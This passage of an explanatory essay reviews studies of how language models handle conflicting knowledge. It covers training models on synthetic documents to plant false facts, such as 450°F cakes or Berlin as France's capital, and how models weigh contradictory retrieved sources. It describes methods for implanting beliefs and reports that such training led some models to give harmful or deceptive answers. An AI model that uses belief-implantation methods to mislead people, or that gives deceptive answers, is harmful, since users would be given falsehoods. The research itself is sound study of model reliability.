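Most experiments on this question teach a model something false, because researchers can then check whether the true answer it had already learned survives. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues used 24 false facts. For each one, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

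Some of the facts were plausible, such as a golfer's 2022 decision to turn down a rival tour. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claims that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The trained models used most of the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They usually repeated these facts even when told that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the facts for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In one example, the model could still produce the old answer, 350°F, which it described as common advice, but it settled on 450°F.

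Training instilled false claims less consistently when they contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This fits the idea that an answer is harder to displace when many other facts support it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the false facts in the activations of a smaller Llama model. Their strictest probes could separate most of the false facts from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that the difference might come from the style of the artificial documents rather than from any remaining preference for the truth.

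In their other tests, documents that stated the false fact directly and agreed with one another worked best. It made no difference whether the documents named well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Models did learn to favour a reliable source in the experiments where the training text showed which source other documents supported, but here a famous name was the only sign of reliability. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough to change the answer.

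Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the way a falsehood is taught affects how much of the old answer remains. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on two versions of each false fact, one that simply asserted it and one that described a world in which it was true, along with its consequences. Both versions led the model to state the falsehood, but after training on bare assertions, a truth probe was more likely to show that the model still favoured the truth.

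Because of this leftover conflict, models that still favoured the truth more strongly gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions more often. In a related experiment, such answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong solutions to maths problems to over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. These models wrote wrong solutions when asked to solve a problem, but still gave the right answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

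Tian and Rizoiu measured how much the form of the question matters. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained control models on the true versions. They then used the models in a guessing game with eight city cards. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed program picked the card that best fitted its answers. The table shows how often each procedure favoured the false capital, in per cent:

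| Model | Direct question, false training | Game, true training | Game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

The falsehood seems to have replaced the truth almost completely on direct questions, but it seldom won in the game. Part of the gap comes from the program, which can tolerate one wrong answer out of seven. Even on single questions that distinguished the two capitals, though, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true text.

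A correct direct answer can be misleading too. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In these cases the true capital's lead had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, so the model was close to preferring the false capital. Later training on the true statements restored the models' direct answers but not their decisions in the game.

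These studies taught falsehoods to models that had already learned the truth, while developers usually want to correct falsehoods a model has already learned. If the same mechanism applies, a popular myth could survive post-training and reappear when a question is phrased in an unfamiliar way. Post-training has probably contributed to the higher scores on questions about common misconceptions, which is evidence against Brette's "always". But a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the conflict is gone.

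### Retrieval moves the conflict into the prompt

With retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. This works well if the documents are right and agree with each other, but often they disagree. *ConflictScore* cites a finding that searches return contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

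Medical questions show how much the choice of document matters. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, collected 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Scientific evidence supported one answer in each case. The models had to reply "yes" or "no", and these are the percentages they got right:

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
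|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| Correct one only | 97.5 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 70.0 |
| Incorrect one only | 64.5 | 42.3 | 60.8 | 37.8 |
| Both, correct one first | 94.5 | 83.3 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Both, incorrect one first | 81.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 54.4 |

Swapping the order of the two documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points. It still did better with both documents than with none, but Llama did much worse. The test is somewhat harsh because the prompt told the models to answer from the documents, so a model that followed an incorrect one was also following instructions. The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always replied "no" would have scored higher than GPT-4o did with only the incorrect document.

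Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether models faced with two conflicting documents consider where they came from, as a person would. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gave an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalled $9.5 billion.

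In the hardest task, the only relevant document was unreliable. The prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if it wasn't confident. Every model tested still failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable information nearly every time. The models did better when a reliable document was also present. When asked, they could correctly say which sources were better, so they often failed to apply knowledge they had.

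Within a model family, larger models were not clearly better at this. Models that reasoned before answering did much better than those that didn't, apparently because they could write down how reliable they judged each source to be and then use that judgement. Scores fell on pairs of real news articles, where reliable and unreliable reports look more alike. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer reasoning models may well do better.

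Later benchmarks suggest that the problem persists. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on documents that disagreed for different reasons. The best accuracy was 68.0% when facts had changed over time, 61.5% when one document contained misinformation, and 44.3% when the models had to find a flaw in a chain of reasoning. More capable models were generally better at finding the flaw, with accuracy ranging from 24.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 44.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

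When asked to summarise several valid documents, the models tended to rely too heavily on the first. Yang and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't remove this bias, but their example is weak. They compare two versions of one OpenAI model, and the larger one used the documents more evenly.

When a question has no single right answer, a good reply should describe the disagreement. *ConflictScore* measures the share of claims in a reply that some of the supplied documents support and others contradict. A claim that mentions both sides counts as supported, so lower scores are better. On 100 contentious questions, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 51.3% and Qwen3-32B scored 53.9%. With the strongest instructions to give a balanced answer, GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell only to 50.2%, and Qwen3-32B's rose to 55.8%.

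The number of documents on each side matters too. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passages that contradicted what it had learned. The model gave the contradicting answer 49.4% of the time with one such passage and 73.5% with eight. If many websites copy the same mistake, a search could therefore make the model more likely to repeat it.

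Retrieval changed which answer the model gave without removing the remembered one. By shifting the model's activations in a single direction, the researchers raised the share of answers from memory from 17.1% to 47.9%, even with eight contradictory passages in the prompt.

Retrieval therefore only partly answers the claim that models will always be unreliable. It can make a model much more accurate when the search finds a good document, but when the documents conflict, the model's answer still depends on their order and number. Its main advantage over the other remedies is that the dispute is no longer hidden in the model's parameters. If the program shows its sources, users can open them and see who disagrees.
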